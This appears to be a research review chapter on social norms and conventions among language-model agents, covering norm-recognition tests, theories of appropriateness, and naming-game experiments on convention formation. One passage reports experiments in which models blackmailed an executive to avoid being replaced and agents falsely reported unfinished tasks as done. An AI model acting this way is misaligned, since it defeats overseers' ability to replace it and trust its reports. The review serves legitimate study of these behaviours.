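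People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%. Rezaei and colleagues read the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Some models classed an action as sensible when it wasn't, and others identified the relevant norms but prioritised the wrong one. The second kind made up a larger share of the mistakes in models that scored higher overall.

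Part of the gap between models and people comes from the test's design. The researchers used language models to discard questions that could be answered without seeing the clip, which removed many of the easiest ones for a machine. The models also received one still per second, all joined into a single picture, so they could easily miss a gesture. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so 53.7% should not be read as a current score. But the contrast with Strimling and colleagues' results is still informative, because both tests included some of the same model families in the same year. Rating a named behaviour in a named setting is much easier than looking at a scene, working out which norms apply and deciding which one matters most.

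An agent can misapply a norm even if it has the rule in writing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an automated moderator that enforces a ban on slurs so rigidly that it excludes members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur.

### Acting on a norm at a cost

None of these tests requires a model to give anything up to follow a norm. A model loses nothing by picking the considerate option in a quiz. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, the newcomer even got better answers by following the hidden rule, so its failures show that it didn't recognise the rule or couldn't carry it out, not that it put something else first.

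Some researchers compare models' stated values with their choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire about ten basic human values, such as security and benevolence, and then a large set of scenarios in which different choices express different values. The models' questionnaire answers corresponded only modestly to their choices in the scenarios, and people showed a similar gap. The mismatch may partly reflect the method, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the way researchers elicit preferences affects how large the gap between stated and revealed preferences appears. Choosing an option in a written scenario is also a kind of statement, because the choice has no consequences.

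Tests of agents that can use tools come closer to real conduct. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models pursued harmless business goals for fictional companies until a change, such as a new company strategy, threatened those goals. In some runs, models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and some had written beforehand that this was unethical. Those cases show the gap between knowing a norm and following it most clearly, because the same model recognised the norm and broke it within a single run.

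The survey also covers a two-week trial by Shapira and colleagues (2026), in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email, a chat service and persistent memory. Several times an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. That breaks a norm of honest reporting, but it is weaker evidence of a gap between knowing a norm and acting on it, because an agent that misjudges the state of a computer can make a false report without recognising the error.

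A good test would put the same model in the same situation several times and vary only whether breaking the norm would help it finish its task. Suppose that a model, when asked, condemns reading a colleague's private messages in 98% of runs. As an agent, it reads them in 2% of runs when it has no use for them, and in 30% when they contain something it needs for its task. The model recognises the norm, but needing the messages raises the violation rate by 28 percentage points. If it read them in 30% of runs either way, need would not explain the violations, and the model would more likely be failing to connect the norm with what it is doing. Reminding the model of the norm might correct that failure without reducing violations caused by need.

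### Norms as patterns to complete

Leibo and colleagues have a theory that makes a gap of this kind unsurprising. They developed it mainly to explain human behaviour, and, unusually, they model a person as if the brain contained a language model. On this view, people mostly act by completing a pattern rather than by calculating which action would benefit them. They act as though answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

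Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, set this out formally. An agent makes a decision as follows:

1. It receives an observation *o*, in words.
2. It adds further pieces of text, *z*₁ to *z*_K, one at a time. Each is either a relevant memory or the agent's answer to a question such as "What kind of situation is this?"
3. It draws an action *a* from *p*(*a* | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*_K), the probability that its network gives to each continuation of everything so far.
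4. It stores the whole episode in memory.

In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. Her memory includes that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden has a similar effect, but that memory will come to mind in many more situations than Bob's request. If she sees a plate instead of the banana, she doesn't need a rule against eating plates, because the network's weights already make that continuation very unlikely.

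In this theory, norms are therefore stored in two places. Explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, are text that an agent can retrieve from memory. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to somebody, are in the weights, and people follow them without being able to state them precisely. For a language model, this is roughly the difference between what is in the prompt and what the model learned in training.

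Leibo and colleagues also define conventions and norms without referring to payoffs. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. This is looser than Lewis's definition, since nobody has to prefer conforming or expect others to conform. A sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval, and a behaviour is normative if a convention of sanctioning, shared among strangers, encourages it. On this account, people tut at queue-jumpers because that is what people like them do in that situation. Unlike the models of punishment in the previous section, this theory doesn't need to give agents a reward for punishing.

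On this theory, an ethics questionnaire and a job at a struggling company evoke different patterns because they are different situations. A network that has learned from thousands of thrillers may predict blackmail as a likely continuation of a story about a desperate employee with a compromising email, even if it condemns blackmail when asked. The theory also suggests changing the role or the description of the situation as a remedy. If Leibo and colleagues are right, rewording the agent's role should change how often it breaks a norm even when the costs and benefits stay the same.

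Leibo and colleagues would also rather have AI systems behave appropriately in each setting than serve a single set of values, the goal of much alignment research. An assistant for comedy writers could then say things that a teaching assistant can't. The researchers think that societies hold together despite deep disagreement because people share ways of preventing and settling conflicts, and that trying to align everyone may end with one group imposing its values on others. Their approach answers the complaint about averaged judgements, but somebody still has to decide whose sense of what is appropriate counts when people in a setting disagree.

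The theory's flexibility makes it hard to test. A bribe, a threat or a reward can all be part of the context, so anything an agent does can count, after the fact, as the most likely completion. Leibo and colleagues accept that reward-based theories can explain much of the same behaviour, and they defend their own theory mainly as the simpler one.

### Rules as a separate component

Other researchers think an agent needs something more explicit. Scheutz and Malle argued in 2014 that robots should have dedicated mechanisms for moral competence, because built-in precautions such as avoiding collisions would not be enough for robots living among people. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, identified four properties of the human norm system that a robot would need to reproduce. People learn norms flexibly, although the norms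 share a general logical format. They also represent norms in structured networks, activate them according to context and update them continuously. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, used this kind of analysis to set requirements for how an artificial agent should store, organise and learn its norms.

One advantage of this design is that people could inspect the rules. If a library starts to allow phone calls, its owner could change one entry in the robot's store of norms and check that the change had worked. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a norm spread across billions of weights.

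Gillian Hadfield, one of Wynn's co-authors, emphasises enforcement. In her account, a community shares a way of classifying behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and its members punish or exclude those who behave unacceptably. Institutions such as courts help by giving everyone the same answer in doubtful cases. A normatively competent agent can find out what a particular community enforces, whatever its rules are, and learning many norms in training is no substitute for this ability.

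Wynn and colleagues' results don't settle the dispute. The editor that simply imitated the established agents' messages did best on average. Another editor, which wrote down the rule it had inferred before applying it, succeeded 12% of the time with GPT-5 Nano, 6% with Qwen3 8B and 63% with Gemma 4 31B. The two low figures could support pattern completion, but Gemma's higher figure suggests that the smaller models may just have been bad at stating rules or carrying them out. The written rules also tended to include the established agents' personal habits. One correctly required the symbol that the community enforced, but also required another symbol and two words that were only habits.

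Other failures look more like pattern-matching. When the rule was to begin each message with an invented word, Qwen3 8B followed it by direct imitation 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax". An agent that had represented the rule as "begin with this word" should have found both words about equally easy.

A sharper experiment would keep everybody's behaviour the same and change only what is punished. For example, established members of two communities might nearly always write in lower case and end their messages with a tick. One community would refuse to answer newcomers who leave out the tick, and the other would refuse to answer those who use capitals. An agent that copies common behaviour will do both things in both communities, while one that tracks enforcement will learn a different rule in each and should drop the unenforced habit once it becomes a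 disadvantage.

If language models learned to pass this test unaided, that would count against the need for a separate component. It would not refute Leibo and colleagues, whose agents can take in a refusal as one more piece of context. If stronger models kept failing, and succeeded only when designers gave them a separate record of rules and penalties, that would support the need for a separate component. Wynn and colleagues did not test a dedicated store of norms like the one Malle and Scheutz have in mind, because the two editors they designed to attend to sanctions were language models working from prompts.

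## Do language-model agents form conventions, or recall them from training?

Language-model agents in a group may agree because they influenced one another or because they all learned the same thing from their training text. The naming game helps separate these explanations because the agents choose among several letters, and no human norm dictates which one to pick.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran this game with groups of 24 to 200 agents. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list, usually of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. In the prompt, the researchers describe a 100-round "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2 and ask which letter Player 1 should pick. They don't mention a group or reveal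 that Player 2 may be a different agent each time. Agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

Each prompt also lists the agent's last five interactions, with both players' choices and the payoffs. The program shuffles the letters for every agent at every interaction, so agents cannot reach agreement by always picking the first item on the list. All the agents in a group run on the same model. The four models are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, all from 2023 or 2024.

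At first most pairs failed to match, but then one letter quickly took over. Groups of 24 agreed within about 15 rounds, except for the Llama 2 groups, which took longer. The number of interactions in a round was proportional to the group's size. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups of Llama 3 agents choosing from all 26 letters.

### A preference that only groups show

Ashery and colleagues also examined which letters the groups settled on. They distinguish individual bias, an agent's preference among equivalent options before it has interacted with anyone, from collective bias, a group's tendency to settle on one option more often than its members' individual biases would predict. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, individual bias was enough to explain the result. The agents overwhelmingly chose A before playing anyone, and the groups settled on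 A.

The results were more surprising when agents had only two letters, Q and M, to choose from:

| Model | New agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |

(The supplement appears to misprint the Llama 2 percentage, so the figure given here is based on the reported p-value.) None of the models had a statistically significant preference at the start. New Llama 3 agents chose Q slightly more often, yet every Llama 3 group settled on M.

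The evidence is weaker for Claude. Its groups split 26 to 14, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. The effect also depends on the letters. With F and J, Llama 3 groups split 24 to 16, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to how agents use their memories. After a match, an agent repeated the successful letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched letters 97.3% of the time. These habits were almost the same for Q and M, but a difference appeared after two failures. An agent that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. The two figures would be the same if the letters were interchangeable to the model.

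By their third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56% of the time. They therefore encountered M and succeeded with it more often, and the usual feedback in favour of the majority then made M the convention.

If agents always kept their letter after a success and switched after a failure, a Q player and an M player who met would trade letters, and the number of players using each would never change. A group that started with 12 of each would stay evenly split. Consensus must therefore come from exceptions to these habits and from the older interactions in the agents' memories.

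### How many agents it takes to change the letter

Ashery and colleagues then gave every agent a memory filled with successful matches on one letter and added a committed minority that always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to convert the group:

| Model | Group size | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
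| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In three of the four models, M was harder to replace than Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q even when nobody was committed to M. Claude's groups, which had shown the weakest preference for M, resisted switching from M to Q as much as from Q to M.

Claude's figure is close to the roughly 25% that Centola and colleagues found in human groups, but the range from zero to two thirds suggests that language models have no common tipping point. The figures are also rough, because Ashery and colleagues ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3, and for the other models they counted only conversions within 30 rounds. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, which probably made them easier to convert, as shorter memories did in Centola and colleagues' simulations.

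These experiments also show that the agents usually changed their behavior when enough of their partners did, unlike Mellema and colleagues' right-preferring pedestrians.

### The case that the models already knew

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the experiment's memory rule itself makes convergence likely. They say the simulation code deletes an agent's other words after a match, as in the original naming game. The agent is then bound to favour the word that worked, so its choice would be weak evidence about the language model.

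The published accounts leave some doubt about what the agents remembered. Ashery and colleagues describe this deletion only for a theoretical model used for comparison. They say the language-model agents' prompt includes recent failures as well as successes, and the full list of letters. Yet in their reply to the critique, they defend the deletion rule as a standard part of the naming game and say they implemented it.

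The agents' choices don't fit the original rule, whatever the code does. When a Llama 3.1 agent had matched on Q and then met a player who chose M, it chose M next time in 94% of cases. Under the original rule, it would know at most Q and M and choose between them at random, so it would choose M no more than half the time.

The objection applies more clearly to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), where the language model only answers yes or no when it receives a word. A program treats the answer as a success or a failure and updates the inventories by the original rules, so the program carries out much of the process that leads to agreement.

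Even if Barrie and Törnberg are right about the code, a deletion rule can explain only why agents agree. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their reply that such a rule treats every word alike. It therefore cannot explain why all 40 groups settled on M rather than Q.

Barrie and Törnberg's larger worry is data contamination, the presence in a model's training data of the test, or of findings about it. A model may have read about coordination games and simply do what the literature says players do. To find out whether models recognise the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 of them and asked three things:

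- whether the set-up resembled any known model or theory in social science
- what the best move was after a success
- how the game would converge globally

Barrie and Törnberg asked each model ten times, and most models identified a coordination game and said that players should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, could say how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that agents adapting to one another would produce the same results as agents reproducing what they have read, so researchers can't tell the two apart. They argue that replacing the letters with obscure symbols wouldn't help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game.

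The answers to these questions show that models can recognise the game when asked, but not that this affects how they play. The prompt states that matching earns points and mismatching loses them, so a model can work out that it should repeat a successful choice even if it has never read a study of coordination games. Asking whether a description resembles a known theory also encourages the model to name one.

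Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that recognition can matter in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In informal tests in early 2024, most of the models they asked said their choices in this game were based on existing research.

### How well the reply holds up

Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that recognising a coordination game doesn't tell an agent which word the group will settle on, because the payoffs are the same for every word. They are right about the payoffs, but a model can still prefer some words to others, as the groups that settled on A show. So their argument rules out knowledge of game theory as the source of a particular convention, but not other things the model has learned.

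Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every answer was one player, so the models probably did not begin the game with a plan for bringing a population to agreement. But that answer simply matches the prompt, which describes a two-player game, and it might change after a model meets several partners who behave inconsistently. Some people in Centola and Baronchelli's naming game guessed that their partner had changed, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave open whether models do the same.

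A model can have learned habits that help populations agree even if it has no information about the population it is in. Similarly, a person who grows up greeting people the way they greet her helps sustain a custom without any theory of how customs spread.

A stronger argument is that the agents did not follow the strategy the models themselves recommended. GPT-4.1 said that rational players would keep their first successful choice for the rest of the game. As noted earlier, a population in which everyone did this would never agree. The agents in the experiment did agree, so they cannot have been following that advice. Ashery and colleagues also report that agents tended to treat their partner as an opponent and sometimes accepted a loss to lower the partner's score, which an agent simply following the textbook strategy would not do.

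Finally, Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that committed minorities could not have succeeded if the agents had been following a script that led to a predetermined word. Barrie and Törnberg could answer that tipping points are in the literature too, but even an agent that had memorised the 25% figure could not have known when to switch, because it had information only about its own last few interactions, not about how many of the others were committed. The wide range of thresholds also counts against the idea that the models were reproducing the human result.

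The groups that dropped Q without any pressure are harder to interpret. Flint Ashery and colleagues see them as a direct challenge to the contamination argument, because a player who knew the standard strategy would have kept the existing convention. That is a fair point against recall of game theory, but these groups moved to the letter that Llama 3.1 already favoured in its responses to past failures, and that tendency must also come from training.

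### What training supplies and what it doesn't

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Training might supply the agents' strategy, the particular word they settle on, or the population's agreement itself, and the evidence differs for each.

The strategy almost certainly comes from training, the model's only source besides the prompt. The prompt gives the payoffs and tells the agent to examine the history, but doesn't say how to use it. Human writing is full of people repeating what worked and copying each other, so a model could learn the strategy without having read any research on conventions.

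One of Ashery and colleagues' checks casts doubt on the narrower claim that the strategy comes from the research literature. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 trained to predict text but not fine-tuned to follow instructions, with two random strings as the names. On average across the two strings, it repeated the name after a success 58% of the time and switched after a failure 44% of the time, compared with 99% and 97% for the fine-tuned model.

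The version without fine-tuning had been trained on whatever game theory was in its pretraining text, yet it hardly played the strategy. Fine-tuning may therefore matter more than knowledge of game theory, perhaps because it teaches a model to act on the goal and history in its prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions played with different names, and Ashery and colleagues used a compressed copy of the version without fine-tuning. They also read that version's probabilities directly but sampled from the fine-tuned one at a low temperature, which makes its most likely answer even more common.

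Training also influences which word wins. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they preferred A from the start. When they could choose only Q or M, they had no measurable preference at first, but they responded differently to equivalent histories, and this was enough to make M win every time in two of the models. This doesn't mean that any human text presents M as the better choice, since the bias could be an accidental product of how a model represents letters. The strength of the bias also varied between models.

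There is much less reason to think the models recalled the population's agreement from training. If 24 agents chose independently between two equally likely letters, they would all choose the same one only about once in 8 million attempts. The agents in the experiment started close to this even split and agreed after seeing one another's choices, so the agreement depended on their interaction.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) adds evidence from a version with no rewards. In groups of 24 GPT-4o agents choosing among three labels, each label won in some runs. If the agents had all been recalling the same answer, the same label should have won every time.

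Tanaka explains this with a simple model in which each agent holds a probability for every label. Suppose there are two labels, "cat" and "dog", and every agent gives each a probability of 0.5. A speaker must choose one and happens to say "dog". If the listener moves its probability for "dog" a fifth of the way towards 1, that probability rises to 0.6, and the listener becomes more likely to say "dog" to someone else. If agents could share their exact probabilities, everyone would report 0.5 and nothing would change. On this account, agents treat each other's chance choices as evidence, and the group amplifies those choices into a convention. As groups get larger, the outcome depends more on weak biases and less on chance.

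On this evidence, the agents did form a convention, but they used habits they had already learned. Barrie and Törnberg are right that we cannot tell from the outcome alone where those habits came from. Their argument is much weaker for the agreement itself, because no single agent could see it or bring it about.

### Tests that could separate recall from interaction

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that could not have appeared in the training data. Language models that formed conventions in such a game could not be repeating published results about it. A new game would have no human results for comparison, so researchers would also have to run it with people. Even if the models did form conventions, they might be using a general habit of copying that they had learned from human text.

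An easier option is to change a familiar game so that the familiar behaviour is no longer rewarded. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with 12 open-weight models. One version of his naming game rewards players for choosing different names. An agent that responds to the payoffs will try to avoid its partner's choice, so one that keeps trying to match it is following a script.

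Bin Tareaf made this kind of change to the ultimatum game. Players divide 100 points, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder that wants more points should therefore reject anything below 40. Bin Tareaf presented fixed offers between 10 and 50 to find each model's threshold for accepting. Only one model, the only one trained for reasoning, had the threshold that the payoffs required. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. Three showed no threshold, and one showed the threshold typical of people.

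Only that last model clearly behaved as if it were recalling human results. Most of the others neither reproduced the human pattern nor responded fully to the payoffs, so a model that fails to follow the incentives isn't necessarily reciting an experiment.

Bin Tareaf's naming game also shows that a shared preference can look like agreement reached through interaction. In his basic version, 24 agents saw the same ten names in the same order. Groups formed conventions, but apparently because the agents already favoured the same names. When he gave each agent its own random order, groups running on seven of the eight models still formed conventions but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and groups running on the eighth no longer formed them reliably. In this version he also replaced unreadable replies with a random name instead of the first on the list, so the new order may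 not account for the whole delay.

Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so a shared order cannot explain their results. Bin Tareaf's experiment supports their main finding, because interaction still produced conventions after he disrupted the shared preference. But his models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and small changes in presentation could have large effects. One model stopped forming conventions when its persona, the description of the character it should play, appeared as a table instead of a sentence.

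Researchers could test for contamination more directly by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the literature on coordination games. If both formed conventions equally readily, knowledge of that literature could not be necessary. If only the model trained on the literature formed them, that would strongly support Barrie and Törnberg. This test could not settle whether the strategy comes from human data in general, because removing every description of people cooperating or copying each other would leave very little text to train on.

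Researchers could also look inside the model as it plays. Barrie and Törnberg mention sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. Researchers might find a feature that becomes active when the model reads about coordination games, then check whether it is also active during the naming game. If it is, that would show recognition during play, which is better evidence than an answer to a direct question. To show that recognition affects the agents' choices, researchers would also have to suppress the feature and see whether the choices change.

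Barrie and Törnberg also suggest measuring perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. A model that gives each word in a text a probability of one quarter, for example, has a perplexity of 4. If a model's perplexity is much lower for an experiment's published instructions than for a new, equally plain description of the same rules, the published wording was probably in its training data. But this would not show that the model used that text in the experiment, and a normal perplexity would not rule out that it had learned the game from other sources.

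Recognition is harder to avoid with newer models. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a test in which six recent models read the instructions from 576 social simulations and correctly identified what the researchers were studying in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier test with older models, the figure was 50.8%, but that test covered only 39 papers, so the difference may partly reflect which studies were included.

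The training data for the models in the original experiment could have included accounts of human naming games, but probably not of the experiment itself. The version of Claude that Ashery and colleagues used dates from June 2024, four months before they posted their preprint. Training data for a model trained today may include their prompt, their results and their dispute with Barrie and Törnberg.

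## What decides which convention a group of language models settles on?

In Ashery and colleagues' experiment, groups of Llama 3 agents always settled on M rather than Q, although new agents showed no preference for it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested how much the outcome depends on the words, the model and the number of agents. They ran the same game with four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B), eleven pairs of words, and groups of two to about ten thousand agents. Every agent in a group used the same model.

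### Replacing the model with a lookup table

Calling a language model for every choice that 10,000 agents make would be very expensive. Flint and colleagues avoided this by relying on the limited number of histories the game can produce. An agent remembers at most five interactions, and each interaction can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each choose one of two words. That gives one empty memory, four memories of one interaction, 16 of two, and so on up to 1,024 of five, for a total of 1,365.

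For each memory, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and recorded its logits, the scores that a language model computes for every possible next piece of text. They kept only the scores *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the two permitted words and turned them into a probability:

P(word 1) = e^(*w*₁/*T*) / (e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*))

*T* is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. If one word scores 1 higher than the other, the model chooses it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, the temperature in these experiments. A simulated agent then looks up the probabilities for its current memory and uses them to draw a word, without calling the model again.

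The shortcut seems to work. For Phi-4, the researchers compared 64 of these probabilities, each with 1,000 live answers. Four differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. In three test cases, the simulated groups also chose each word about as often as groups of live models did.

The method is practical only with very few words. With ten words, each interaction could have 100 outcomes, and an agent with five interactions in memory could have any of 10 billion histories. Flint and colleagues therefore studied only two words at a time, so their results may not apply to groups with many options.

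### Interaction can amplify, create or reverse a preference

The researchers ran each combination of model and word pair 1,000 times with 24 agents. They compared how often a new agent chose a word with how often a whole group settled on it. Three patterns appeared in both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

| Effect of interaction | Word pair | New agents | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifies a preference | American, Mexican | lean towards "Mexican" | favour "Mexican" more strongly |
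| Creates a preference | White, African | are neutral | favour "African" |
| Reverses a preference | straight, gay | lean towards "straight" | favour "gay" |

A group can reverse new agents' preference for one word because agents' responses to their histories can favour the other, as Llama 3.1's did with M. Suppose that new agents choose "straight" 60% of the time and repeat any word that has just succeeded. After a mismatch, agents who said "straight" switch 90% of the time, but those who said "gay" switch only 30% of the time. In the first round, 36% of agents match on "straight", and 48% are in mismatched pairs, with 24% having said each word. In the next round, the share choosing "straight" is 0.36 + 0.24 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.3, or about 46%. Most agents now choose "gay", and the usual feedback can enlarge that majority.

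When the choice was between "her" and "his", new agents behaved almost identically in all four models, but groups running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 groups favoured "his". For each pair of words, Llama 3.1 groups chose the same one in nearly every run, whereas interaction had only mild effects on GPT-4o. A developer therefore can't predict a group's convention by testing one agent or by watching groups that run on another model.

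Flint and colleagues chose word pairs that earlier research had found sensitive to social bias. But the agents were only trying to match a partner's word, and the prompt had nothing to do with people. So a group settling on "African" is not evidence of how its members would treat anyone.

### Why larger groups are more predictable

As the researchers added agents, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and finally 1.00. With every model and word pair, all groups above a certain size that reached agreement chose the same word. Two agents were enough with Llama 3.1 and the pair "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". Size can also change which word is favoured, since Llama 3.1's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more.

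Chance matters less in larger groups for the same reason that a large opinion poll is more reliable than a small one. Suppose that, once agents have some history, each chooses "African" with a probability of 0.55. A majority will choose it about 63% of the time in a group of 11, about 84% in a group of 101, and about 99.9% in a group of 1,001. A small group may quickly agree on the other word after a few lucky matches, but in a large group such accidents nearly cancel out.

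Flint and colleagues also worked out what would happen in an infinitely large group, where chance cancels out completely. This is called a mean-field model. It tracks the share *x*ₖ of agents that have each possible memory *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term on the right covers agents who had memory *k* and replace it when they interact. The second covers agents who acquire it. An agent with memory *i* meets one with memory *j* with probability *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*), which follows from the lookup table, is the probability that the first agent then has memory *k*. The equation is deterministic and every agent starts with an empty memory, so each combination of model and word pair has only one possible outcome. Larger simulated groups follow the predicted course more closely.

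Flint and colleagues also used the equation to predict whether a convention would last once a group had adopted it. They started with everyone using one word and calculated whether small departures would die out. With GPT-4o, they die out for both "White" and "African". A large group that starts with no convention will always reach "African", but one that already uses "White" should keep it. With Llama 3.1, departures from "White" grow, so a large group would abandon that convention even without a committed minority. Something similar may explain why Ashery and colleagues' Llama 3.1 groups gave up Q when no agent was committed to M.

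Occasionally a group doesn't settle on either word. Large groups of Llama 3.1 agents often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more", and the equation also predicts that both words in these pairs will stay in use.

### When does a group agree at all?

Flint and colleagues' agents earned points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed that incentive in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025). They first released the work in 2024. *Science Advances* published it in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

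Half of the agents start with one opinion and half with the other. At each step, a program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and prompts it to choose one opinion to support. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, doesn't see its own current opinion and gets no reward for agreeing. Models tend to prefer some names to others, such as "yes" to "no", so the researchers called the opinions *k* and *z* and kept swapping the two names at random so that a preference for one letter couldn't steadily favour either opinion.

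With 50 agents, groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed, an average of ten updates per agent.

De Marzo and colleagues explain these differences with a single number, the majority force β, which measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most of its group holds. Let *m* be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is then approximately

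P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The formula fitted nine of the ten models, with GPT-3.5 Turbo the exception. When β is zero, an agent ignores the others and chooses at random. When β is very large, it always joins the majority.

Suppose 60% of a group hold the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent chooses that opinion 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks as agents update. With β = 2, the agent chooses it 69% of the time, and the majority grows. The threshold is β = 1, where the agent chooses it almost exactly 60% of the time. When β is below 1, a large group stays close to an even split.

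A β above 1 produces a lasting majority, but it may not include everyone. The majority stops growing when agents choose the leading opinion exactly as often as it is already held, which happens when *m* = tanh(β*m*). For β = 2, *m* ≈ 0.96, so about 98% of the agents hold the leading opinion. In a group of 50, that leaves one dissenter on average, and often none by chance. De Marzo and colleagues count a group as coordinated once everyone agrees, so a group of 50 will probably reach that point before long. In a group of 1,000, the same β leaves about 20 dissenters, who will almost never all switch at the same time.

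Full agreement therefore has a stricter threshold, which rises with the size of the group. The share of dissenters is roughly e^(−2β), so a group of *N* agents has about *N*e^(−2β) of them. De Marzo and colleagues' threshold, β = (ln *N*)/2, is the point where that number falls to one. The time a group needs to agree grows logarithmically with its size above this threshold but exponentially below it, so large groups below the threshold never agree in practice.

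For 50 agents the threshold is 1.96, so β = 2 only just exceeds it. The formula is also approximate, because De Marzo and colleagues derive it from a condition whose solution is closer to (ln 2*N*)/2. That gives 2.30 for 50 agents, which is above β = 2. We should therefore treat a group of 50 agents with β = 2 as a borderline case.

For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The two met at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The researchers also let a group of 150 Llama 3 agents split whenever it failed to agree. It split repeatedly until the smaller groups, including one of 25 agents, were small enough to agree.

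De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only about 200 personal relationships, and conclude that some models can coordinate in larger groups than people can without institutions. This comparison is weak because nobody tested people on the same task. The agents also had a complete, up-to-date list of everyone's opinions, whereas people in a large informal group would have to find out and remember what the others thought.

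### Is the size limit a failure to count?

Group size could be limited because agents give the majority less weight in a large group, or because they have more trouble telling which side is ahead. De Marzo and colleagues tested the second explanation by giving the models lists of letters and asking for the most common one. With 501 letters and a fairly close split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. Most models did about as well with long lists as with short ones. The researchers concluded that the decline in β came from the social wording of the task and not simply from poor counting.

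Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, reached the opposite conclusion after testing the original prompt on six models. When 75% of the group held one opinion, the models followed the majority at every group size. They had trouble doing so in larger groups only when the majority was slight. Itkin then gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side as well as the list. GPT-4o's β stopped falling as the group grew, which suggests that the model had been failing to extract the totals from the list.

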